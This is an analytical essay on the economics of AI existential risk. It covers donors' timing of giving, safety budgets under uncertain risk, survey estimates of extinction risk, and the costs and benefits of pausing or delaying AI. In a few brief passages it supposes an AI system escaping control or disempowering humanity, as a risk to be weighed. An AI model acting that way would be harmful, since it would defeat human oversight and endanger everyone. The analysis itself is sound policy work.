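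Impatient donors already spend more in the early years than patient donors would like, so an early gift from a patient donor adds to that excess. The same money does more good in later years that the others neglect. Impatient donors gain from moving first, because they can spend quickly and leave the later years to someone else. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, also finds that patient donors often do best to invest everything until they are rich enough to subsidise the others' later spending.

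A donor's patience matters much less when the window is ten years. Adding the donor's own discount rate to h in the formula above shows why. At a 5% return and with no deadline, a donor who discounts at 3% should spend 2% of capital a year, and one who discounts at 1% should keep saving. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and makes leftover money worthless, the first should spend 16% a year and the second 14%.

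Expecting AI soon affects a donor's plans in the same way as impatience, so disagreement about when AI will arrive could replace differences in patience in Trammell's argument. By the same logic, donors who expect AI later should let the others pay for early work and save their own money for the 2030s. This works only if the others spend enough and have good reasons for expecting AI soon.

Even without such interactions, either giving now or saving can be better. Dickens (2020), in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, tried several simple models and found no strong case for either. Saving looked better if the cause wasn't growing and no one else contributed, while faster growth in outside spending favored giving now.

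### Saving up to buy research from AI

In Forethought's 2026 podcast about early-stage research, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for saving most philanthropic money to spend during an intelligence explosion. This is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think investments might grow 10- to 100-fold before or during it. AI workers would also remove the hiring bottleneck that keeps organisations from growing quickly.

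On this view, the best time to spend begins when AGI arrives, whereas in the earlier models AGI's arrival was the deadline. Forethought's note on timelines explains why this appeals to a large funder. Once an AI system can do a job, the funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as the money allows, without searching for them.

MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of the budget before the end of 2029, according to Manifund's reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (August 2026). Manifund thinks the share should be 30–50%. It runs a platform for funding charitable projects, so it has an interest in donors giving sooner, but its arguments don't depend on that.

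A calculation with two periods helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a donor can spend now or in the intelligence explosion, and research in each period rises with the 0.3 power of what the money buys. Savings grow by a factor g and labour becomes c times cheaper, and there is a chance q that people can still use the savings to reduce the risk. The best share to spend now is

1/(1 + (q·(gc)^0.3)^(1/0.7))

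The table assumes a 50% chance. It bases the price of labour on the 37-fold difference between the hourly costs of AI agents and human researchers in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

| Growth of savings | Spend now if labour costs the same later | Spend now if it is 37 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 67% | 30% |
| 10-fold | 50% | 18% |
| 100-fold | 27% | 7% |

A figure near MacAskill's 5% requires both a 100-fold return and much cheaper labour, while Manifund's 30–50% fits a more ordinary boom. The chance q matters just as much. If it is 10% instead of 50%, a donor who expects 10-fold growth and cheap labour should spend 68% now instead of 18%. These figures assume that AI labour can fully replace human researchers, which so far is closer to the truth for problems with good benchmarks than for others.

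Manifund's main objection is that much of the money likely to go to AI safety will grow as fast as anything MacAskill's donor could buy, because it belongs to other donors who hold shares in AI companies and can't yet sell them. In Manifund's example, $1 billion is half of this year's philanthropic funding. If every AI investment grows tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, about 1% of the trillion dollars a year that philanthropists will then be giving.

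This objection holds if diminishing returns start afresh every year. With the exponent of 0.3, adding one dollar to $2 billion this year does nearly eight times as much good as adding ten dollars to $1 trillion later. If labour later fell to one thirty-seventh of its current price, the advantage would shrink to 2.6 times. But the objection fails if research adds up to one total before a deadline, because a unit of research is then worth the same whenever someone does it. A dollar saved until it becomes ten would buy 370 times as many units at the lower labour price.

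Real safety work includes both kinds. A training method that corrects a known failure is probably as useful if an AI system discovers it in 2029 as if a person discovers it now, provided developers still have time to use it. A new organisation needs years to work out what to do and earn trust, and spending more later can't make up for those years. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about advocacy groups that need a track record before policymakers will listen to them. MacAskill also thinks the best gifts today are often those that let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund replies that ordinary giving already does much of this, because it builds organisations and gives donors practice.

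Saving carries risks that a 100-fold return doesn't offset. MacAskill and Davidson mention that a donor's values may drift over a long period of saving, and suggest handing control of the money to an independent foundation with binding rules. MacAskill also worries that giving well at scale may depend on real-world lessons that AI labour can't speed up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the comments on Manifund's reply, thinks that by the time the savings are spent, people will either have already lost or be winning with plenty of money available, and that investing in AI may itself speed up the danger.

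The best time to spend may depend mainly on how long the intelligence explosion lasts. Forethought's own scenario for 2027 leaves limited time to use AI labour before much more capable systems arrive. Cook assumed in 2022 that doubling spending after a last-minute warning would produce only 3.5% more research, because a few people inside the leading company would have to do it. If funders can hire thousands of AI systems to do research by then, 3.5% is far too low. But funders would still have to buy access to the best models, which their developers may prefer to use themselves, and people would need time to check the results before anyone relied on them.

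## How should a planner choose when the risk and the effect of spending are unknown?

With Jones's figure for the effectiveness of spending, and with every year's cost counted, the best yearly spending rate rises from zero to 15.8% of GDP as the ten-year risk rises from 2% to 10%. Published estimates of the risk from AI cover a much wider range, and hardly anyone has estimated how far spending would reduce it. A planner still has to choose a rate, and some common ways of averaging over the possibilities give the wrong one.

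### Estimates of the risk

The best-known estimates of AI risk come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One version of their question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

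Newer figures come from smaller and more selected groups. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for people who work on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with a range from 5% to 95%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This is an opinion about policy rather than a probability estimate.

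Several researchers at the leading laboratories also gave personal estimates in 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports three, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports a fourth. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists figures for company heads and the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants.

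| Who | Event and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Existential-risk experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 4.75% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction from AI within ten years | Above 10% |
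| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction from AI, no date | At least 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Extinction from AI, no date | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, though he gave no number.

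Of these figures, only Hubinger's is for a ten-year window. Converting the others to ten-year risks requires an assumption about when the danger comes. If the summit's 25% is spread evenly up to 2100, the ten-year risk is 3.8%. If half of it falls in the next ten years, when most attendees expect AGI, the ten-year risk is 12.5%. Using Jones's figure for the effectiveness of spending, the best yearly rate is 5.3% of GDP for the lower risk and about 18% for the higher one. Both rates are too high in one respect, because disempowerment need not kill anyone and a VSL measures only the value of preventing deaths. One attendee put the risk of extinction itself below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment.

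### Criticisms and replies

Shendruk calls these probabilities hunches expressed as percentages. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no record to calculate them from, and averaging many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI risk have no special evidence or models that would make their guesses better than anyone else's.

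Other critics object specifically to the AI Impacts survey. Lashkari quotes two of them. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls it part of a well-funded panic campaign by effective altruists, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, thinks its questions take the point of view of people already worried about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the complaint that speculation about the future distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

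In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and that about 95% of those who began finished. If worried researchers had driven the result, people who had barely thought about the subject should have given lower answers, but their median was also 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The effect can be large when people do select themselves. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean of 50.5% when asked nearly the same question.

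It doesn't address another of Lashkari's worries, that people unused to very small probabilities give estimates too close to the middle of the scale. Someone who answers 5% may believe the probability is closer to one in ten thousand, in which case the best budget would be zero.

Grace concedes that the answers are rough and probably not reliable forecasts, but argues that every policy depends on some guess about the future. That seems right, because someone who spends nothing for want of a probability is acting as if the ten-year risk were below about 2.4%, or as if safety work were even less productive than Jones assumes. The critics are right that the numbers aren't measurements, but they haven't shown that the low estimates are any better founded than the high ones.

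### When the danger would arrive

Growiec and Prettner compare predicted dates for transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. The dates range from 2027 in two well-known scenarios to 2047 in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and the Metaculus median in April 2026 was 2032. The summit attendees' median was 2033, with individual answers between 2027 and 2045.

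The wording of the question alone can shift such dates by decades. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave 2047 when asked about machines that could do every task, but 2116 when asked about automating every occupation. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that journalists and others have reported the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations.

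Experts also disagree widely about particular milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

### Choosing one rate

Suppose the baseline risk is 5% over ten years and half of it is mitigable. There is a 50% chance that safety spending does nothing and a 50% chance that it works, in which case spending a full year's GDP would remove 80% of the mitigable risk. People would spend 8.8% of GDP a year if they knew that it worked and nothing if they knew that it didn't, an average of 4.4%.

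But 4.4% is the average of what two better-informed planners would do. The planner who has to decide now pays the same cost in both worlds and gets the benefit in only one, so the expected return on every dollar is half of what it would be if spending certainly worked. The condition for the best rate becomes

e^(kTs) = ½ × k × B × (1 − s)²

with k at 1.61 and B at 3.05 years of consumption. The first dollar returns $2.46 in expectation, and the best rate is 5.0%.

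The table compares this with three shortcuts. The net gain is the expected value of the risk removed minus the loss of consumption.

| Method | Yearly rate | Expected net gain (years of consumption) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two separate best rates | 4.4% | 0.31 |
| Best single rate | 5.0% | 0.32 |
| Assume the average effectiveness, ξ = 0.4 | 6.2% | 0.30 |
| Assume the average productivity, k = 0.8 | 8.9% | 0.19 |

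Averaging the separate rates does little harm here only by luck. If the chance that spending works is 20%, averaging gives 1.8% of GDP a year, but the right amount is zero because even the first dollar returns just 98 cents.

Jones's simulations have this defect as well as the problem with units. The published mean of 8.1% and the corrected mean of about 0.5% are both averages of the best rates for millions of planners who each know the true risk and effect of spending. If a planner had to choose one rate for all of Jones's baseline ranges, the first dollar would return only 49 cents on average, so the best choice would be to spend nothing. If the risk could be anything up to 10%, the best single rate would be a little over 4%.

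### Which unknowns the planner can average

In full, the quantity that the planner maximises is

T·u(1 − s) + (1 − δ0[1 − φ + φe^(−kTs)])·βV

The baseline risk δ0 enters the expression only as a multiplier, so the expression's expected value depends only on the mean of δ0. Someone certain of a 5% risk should therefore choose the same budget as someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of no risk and a 20% chance of a 25% risk. With Jones's effectiveness, that budget is 8.3% of GDP a year, whereas averaging the best budgets for each possible risk would give 5.1%. The same reasoning applies to the mitigable share and the value of survival.

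The gap between the median and the mean in surveys is therefore important. If the 2023 answers were ten-year risks, the median of 5% would justify spending 8.3% and the mean of 16.2% would justify 21%. A planner who treats each respondent as equally likely to be right should use the mean, but one who thinks the highest answers come from people who are bad at probabilities has a reason to prefer something nearer the median. AI Impacts switched from means to medians in its analysis of the timeline answers, but said it was unsure which was more suitable.

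Only the mean risk matters if the planner's beliefs about the risk are independent of beliefs about how productive spending is. Otherwise, the best spending rate also depends on how the two are related. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and spending works in just one of those cases. The average risk is 5% and the chance that spending works is one half either way, but the best rate is 8.2% if spending works when the risk is 9% and zero if it works when the risk is 1%. People who expect AI to be very dangerous often also expect alignment to be hard, so the second case deserves some weight.

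Productivity and the length of the window appear inside the exponential, so a planner needs to know more than their averages. When work is highly productive, there is soon little risk left to remove, which is why the planner who assumed the average productivity overspent so badly. To see the effect of the window, suppose a 5% risk will arrive in either 5 or 20 years with equal odds, and effectiveness is 0.5. The best rate is 16.9% if the window is known to be 5 years and 1.5% if it is known to be 20. Those rates average 9.2%, and the best rate for a window of the average length, 12.5 years, is 5.9%. But the best constant rate when the length is unknown is only 3.6%, because if the window is long, people pay that rate for four times as long, and fewer of them live to enjoy the benefit.

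### Planning for the worst

Everything above assumes that the planner has probabilities to average. Lashkari suggests that society might be averse to ambiguity, meaning that it dislikes unknown probabilities more than known ones. Under the rule on Lashkari's slides, a planner lists all the plausible probabilities of catastrophe, judges each budget by the probability that makes it look worst, and picks the budget that does best by that measure.

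If only the baseline risk is uncertain, the rule tells the planner to use the highest plausible estimate. With a range of 1% to 10% and Jones's figure for the effectiveness of spending, the planner spends 15.8% of GDP a year. If Williams's 70% counts as plausible, the same model gives 36% of GDP. The budget therefore depends on which estimates the planner considers plausible, and the rule gives no way to decide that.

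Doubt about how much the spending achieves has the opposite effect. If the money might achieve nothing, a planner who prepares for the worst case spends nothing, however high the risk. With a risk of up to 10% and an effectiveness of at least 0.2, the rule gives 7.2%. Caution about the danger raises spending, but caution about wasting money lowers it, so ambiguity aversion isn't in itself an argument for a larger budget.

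Minimising the largest possible regret is less extreme. In the example where spending either works or doesn't, a rate of 3.6% leaves the planner at most 0.38 years of consumption worse off than someone who knew which was true. The planner needs no probabilities to work this out.

### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that expected-value calculations fail for some catastrophes. He was writing about climate change, where nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be or how quickly probability falls as outcomes get worse. If it falls slowly, the distribution has a fat tail.

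If risk aversion (θ) is 2, each halving of consumption makes another dollar four times as valuable. Suppose each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before. Each halving then adds the same amount to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. Because there is no limit to the number of halvings, that value is infinite, and people should give up almost everything they have today to be slightly safer.

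William Nordhaus replied that this result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if that value has a ceiling, the willingness to pay is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman accepted that there must be some limit, which he compared to a value of a statistical life for the whole of civilisation, but thought the answer would depend heavily on where the limit was.

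Jones's model avoids the infinity because it treats extinction as the loss of a fixed number of years of consumption, and the probability of extinction can't exceed one. A fat tail in people's beliefs about the risk therefore affects the result only by changing the mean. Weitzman's reply is still partly persuasive, because counting one future generation is enough to raise Jones's baseline budget from zero to a large amount.

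Unlimited utility can also favour taking the risk. Growiec and Prettner find that their planner pays a great deal to avoid extinction, and may refuse to build transformative AI at all, unless utility can grow without bound as people get richer. If it can, the expected gains from a successful AI boom can outweigh the loss from extinction. A conclusion for or against taking the risk is a poor basis for a budget if it depends on how utility behaves at infinity.

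### Adjusting as evidence arrives

A planner can change the spending rate during the window. Lashkari recommends a model in which the decision to adopt AI and the information about its dangers develop together, so that people can revise their plans.

In the example where safety spending may be useless, the best fixed rate is worth 0.32 years of consumption. Knowing from the start whether the spending works would raise that to 0.67 years. A planner could instead spend 1% of GDP a year for two years and learn from the results whether the work is effective, then stop if it isn't or spend 10.4% a year for the remaining eight years if it is. This plan is worth 0.65 years, almost as much as knowing from the start.

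A planner who doesn't know when the danger will arrive also gains from being able to change the spending rate over time. If the danger will arrive in either 5 or 20 years, the best plan is to spend 11.8% of GDP a year for five years and then stop if nothing has happened, because the early work will have removed the risk that was worth removing. This plan yields a net gain of 0.27 years of consumption, compared with 0.11 for the best constant rate.

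These cases are favourable because they assume that the catastrophe can happen only at the end of the window and that safety work keeps its value. If the catastrophe could happen in any year, people would be less protected while the planner waited for evidence. The trial also has to give a clear result, and Bowkis and colleagues' doubts about indirect evidence apply here. A false positive would lead to eight years of wasted spending, and a false negative would leave people unprotected.

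### What accurate timelines are worth

Cook used the spending model built with Corlouer to estimate how much a funder would gain from better knowledge of the arrival date. Cook considered a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039, and calculated how much the discounted chance of success rises when a funder who was certain of the wrong timeline becomes certain of the right one and changes the spending schedule to match.

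When the funder is spending capital, the gain is 35% for one who was wrongly convinced of the short timeline and 20% for one who was wrongly convinced of the medium timeline. In a version where the community is using up its capacity for work, the gains are 45% and 18%. Believers in short timelines have more to gain because they may be running down resources that could have grown. Cook thinks the gain of about 20% for believers in medium timelines is probably too low, since funders were spending too slowly even for a medium timeline. He also expects all the gains, which are calculated from guessed inputs, to shrink in a model that allows for more uncertainty.

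A small change in belief hardly improves the outcome. A planner who moves from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timeline, for example, gains little because they were already following a compromise between the two schedules. The net gain also changes little near the best schedule, so a small error in spending loses a disproportionately small share of it. In the earlier example, spending 4.4% of GDP instead of 5.0% loses about 1% of the net gain, while spending 8.9% loses about 40%.

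Research on timelines is therefore most useful to a funder who holds a firm view that the research could overturn. Cook's two medians are twelve years apart. The Metaculus median of 2032 and Ord's of 2038 are six years apart, so a funder choosing between those two would probably gain less from such research.

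## What changes if the risk can also be cut by slowing the technology down?

All the budgets so far assume that AI's arrival date is fixed and that money can only make AI safer. Lashkari objects that making AI safer is hard to separate from slowing it down, because most of the safety measures that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 would also affect how AI develops. For example, a rule that companies must test a model before releasing it also delays the release.

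### The cost of waiting a year

Delay lowers the risk if people use the time to make the technology safer. The price is that everyone gets the benefits later. A one-year delay is worthwhile if

Δp × V + p × v > (1 − p) × L

Here Δp is the cut in risk and p is the risk that remains. V is the value of the future after a successful launch, v is the value of a year of life, and L is the value lost if that future starts a year late. V, v and L are measured in years of current consumption. The term p × v is the expected value of the extra year people would live if a launch that is going to kill everyone were delayed.

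Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year but wouldn't lengthen people's lives, and a year's delay would cut the risk from 5% to 4.5%. Suppose also that people have 40 years left to live, discount the future at 1% a year and value a year of life at six years of consumption.

| Years of current consumption | Risk aversion (θ) of 2 | θ of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the cut in risk | 1.11 | 1.30 |
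| Extra year before a failed launch | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Forgone benefits | 0.68 | 2.48 |
| Worth waiting? | Yes | No |

With θ at 2, extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer, so they lose little by getting it later. A delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by at least 0.17 percentage points. With θ at 1 (log utility), it would have to cut the risk by at least 0.86 points.

Delay and spending are then two ways to reduce the same risk. For the United States, delay has a net cost of about $150 billion per basis point of risk removed if θ is 2, and about $840 billion if θ is 1. Jones's baseline price for safety spending is also about $840 billion per basis point, while Shulman and Thornley's cautious price is $40 billion. If Shulman and Thornley are right, people should spend on safety first and delay only when the cheap options run out. If Jones is right and people are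 fairly risk-averse (θ = 2), delay costs less.

### How much risk could faster growth justify?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should stop using a dangerous AI that makes them richer. In later slides, Jones (2025) weighs growth of 10% a year against a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. People with log utility would accept a 33% risk, but with relative risk aversion (θ) of 2 or 3 they would accept only about 2% or less.

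A simpler model in the 2024 paper explains the difference. In each year that people run AI, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance of extinction. People choose when to switch AI off for good. They should do so when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

A year of life starts out worth six years of consumption, and at a yearly risk of 1%, people switch AI off once it is worth ten. With log utility, the value rises by one each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so it reaches ten only when people are about 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, and the total risk by then is 33%. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, quotes Jones as surprised that people with such preferences would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With θ at 2, the value reaches ten once people are 57% richer, so they switch AI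 off after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4.4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold falls to five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people never switch AI on, whatever their θ.

When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. If θ is 2 and a year of life is worth six units to someone today, it can never be worth more than seven, so in this simple model no amount of wealth could justify a risk above one in seven. Jones finds that this caution applies even to a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite.

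Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model. If AI cut the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. For people who discount their own future at 1% a year, the discounted length of a life would rise from 50 years to 67. They would accept a 25% chance of extinction for that gain, even with θ at 2 or 3. So a planner's tolerance for risk depends mainly on whether AI would cure diseases or just make people richer.

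### Pausing in Jones's model

Jones's simple model has no growth when AI is switched off, which exaggerates the benefit of running it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. In one case, this shortens the optimal time to run AI from 37 years to 15, and in another, AI is no longer worth switching on. In most of the other cases, the difference is modest.

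Houlden then considers a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. The pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. It raises welfare only if θ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The gain is at most 3.27% of the value of the future, and in other cases the pause loses around 0.4%.

A pause helps the less cautious planner more. A cautious planner (one with a high θ) switches AI off after a few years anyway, so a slightly lower yearly risk saves little. This assumes that the off switch works and that people are willing to use it. If AI will run for ever once it starts, the cautious planner has much more to gain from a pause.

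Houlden also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. In the original results, the best choice in many cases was no pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly found local instead of global optima, and the corrected version finds worthwhile pauses that the original table missed. A short pause can be worse than none even when a long one is better, so code that stops at a local optimum can miss the long pause.

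### The people who would die while waiting

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if superintelligent AI could cure ageing, everyone who dies while waiting for it loses centuries of life. These calculations mostly leave out that loss from delay. Bostrom compares launching superintelligent AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

The model counts only people now alive, who have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of failure was below 97%.

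People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch (2.5%), m1 the rate after a successful one (0.07%), and r the rate at which the risk p falls. People should keep waiting as long as

p(m0 + r) > m0 − m1

The table uses this rule to calculate how long they should wait.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
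|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk is high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If it is very fast, most of the risk is soon gone, so a short delay is enough.

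The best wait depends heavily on the assumptions. In the case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, it is eight months. Discounting at 3% a year raises it to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries then count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, people should launch at once. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, and there is no discounting, they should wait almost 11 years. The case for launching soon therefore rests largely on a cure for ageing, which does not yet exist.

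People of different ages should also disagree about how long to wait. At a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left should want to wait four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch.

In a later version of the model, safety research goes fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely. Bostrom also notes that a pause could backfire if it comes too early and discredits later ones, drives the work into secret or military programmes, or becomes permanent. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so they are more a reason to design a pause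 carefully than an argument against having one.

### Counting later generations

Bostrom leaves later generations for future work, but including them changes the answer a great deal. If one person dies and another is born, a planner who counts everyone equally loses far less than Bostrom's planner does. That planner's main reason not to wait is the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause in the meantime. In a simple model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom summarises, people should launch the technology when the proportional gain in safety from waiting has fallen to that background hazard.

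The same rule for waiting applies, with extinction hazards in place of death rates. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would cut it to 0.01%. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait 30 years instead of eight months. Even if safety progress slowed to 1% a year, they should keep waiting until the risk fell to about 8%.

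Discounting brings the two views closer together. If the planner discounts at 1% a year and expects life after the launch to be incomparably better, the 30 years shrink to seven. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that on a standard utilitarian view without discounting, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The two planners disagree much more about timing than about spending. Counting later generations raises the best budget, but both planners would spend on safety if the risk were high enough. On timing, one might launch this year while the other would wait for decades, even if they agree on the risk. The planner who waits also has to believe that safety research will keep making progress all that time and that nobody else will launch first.

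### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Risk aversion (θ) mostly determines how large a chance of immediate extinction Growiec and Prettner's planner would tolerate. In the cases below, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. When θ is 0.7, the planner would accept almost any risk at discount rates of 1–5%. The table's first three columns of figures are theirs. The last column shows their 3% case recalculated with a year of life worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's work.

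| Risk aversion (θ) | 1% discount rate | 3% | 5% | 3%, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 8% |

(One passage in their paper gives 0.0028% for the middle case, but their table and discussion both give 0.28%.)

The near-zero figures come mostly from an assumption about how little people can consume before life stops being worth living. The published results imply a threshold of about one 47,000th of today's consumption, or a little over a dollar a year for an average American. If life is worth living on so little, people today already have almost everything that matters, and more growth is nearly worthless to them. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption with θ at 1.5, and about 47,000 with θ at 2. Evidence on what people pay for safety suggests a figure closer to six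 years. Growiec and Prettner are right that tolerance for risk falls as θ rises, but their conclusion that a planner should refuse AI unless it is almost perfectly safe depends on the dollar-a-year threshold.

They also calculate how much consumption people would give up to remove the danger if nobody could stop AI from arriving. They report this only for θ = 1, because at higher values people would give up nearly all their consumption.

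| Danger removed, with 30% growth | 1% discount rate | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 98% | 87% | 81% |
| 1% chance now and 1% chance after 50 years | 52% | 25% | 18% |
| Certain extinction after 100 years | Almost 100% | 92% | 27% |

People would pay these shares every year forever, so the figures aren't comparable with a ten-year budget. At a discount rate of 3%, the first ten years account for only 26% of the total weight. To make the same sacrifice in ten years, people would have to give up 67% of their consumption each year instead of 25%. For the 10% risk, they would have to give up more than 99.9%.

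For a 1% chance of immediate extinction, like the risk in Jones's baseline, the same method gives 19% a year for ever or 55% a year for ten years. For Jones's planner, removing that risk was worth only about 12% a year for ten years. The estimates differ because Growiec and Prettner count an endless future of very fast growth, worth about 690 years of current consumption, while Jones counts 122 years for people now alive. These percentages are the most that would be worth spending to remove the whole risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but that conclusion also requires evidence that more spending would remove a good part of the danger.

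### When faster growth lowers the risk

Slowing down can also increase the total risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, as Growiec and Prettner restate it, the hazard rate is

m = m̄ × C^ε × x^β

where C is consumption, x is the share of output that people don't withhold for the sake of safety, and m̄, ε and β are constants. Richer societies have more dangerous technology, so the hazard rises with C. But they can also afford more safety, which lowers x. If ε is 1 and β is 2, a society that doubles its consumption has to withhold 29% of its output to keep the hazard where it was. When θ is above 1, people care less about extra consumption as they get richer, so they become willing to withhold more and more. The hazard first rises and then falls, which gives a time of perils.

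Faster growth gets people through the dangerous stage faster. If that stage has a hazard of 1% a year and lasts 20 years, the total risk is 18%. If growth is twice as fast and the stage lasts only 10 years, the total risk is 9.5%. The hazard may peak earlier, but people spend less time near the peak.

The argument against slowing down works if the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology and safety improves because people are richer, but not if safety improves mainly with time. Researchers may need several years to understand a new kind of AI system however rich the world is, in which case doubling the speed of development halves the time to prepare. AI risk seems closer to this second case, at least for the step to superhuman systems. The argument is stronger for dangers that AI might help to end, such as engineered pandemics, because each year of delay prolongs them.

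### Adopting a technology gradually

The choice so far has been between launching and waiting, but people can also start small. Lashkari points to work by economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology when people learn about its dangers over time and can't always undo the harm. They find that adoption should be gradual. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage.

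Suppose full adoption of a technology would bring ten units of benefit a year for 20 years, but there is a 10% chance that it would instead cause an irreversible loss of 1,000 units. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected value of 80 units. If people first use it in a tenth of the economy for a year, where any harm would be a tenth as large, and expand only if no harm appears, the expected value rises to about 162 units. They give up most of one year's benefits but avoid most of the possible loss.

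This argument is persuasive for harms that grow with use, such as fraud or the loss of skills. It is less persuasive for extinction, because a single system that escapes control could cause it, however few companies use that system. A small deployment is useful against that risk only if it reveals the danger before the system can cause a catastrophe.

### When one company slows down

A delay by a single company may barely slow the technology, because its competitors keep going. For example, if a company puts off training its next model by six weeks, dangerous capabilities might arrive only two and a half days later.

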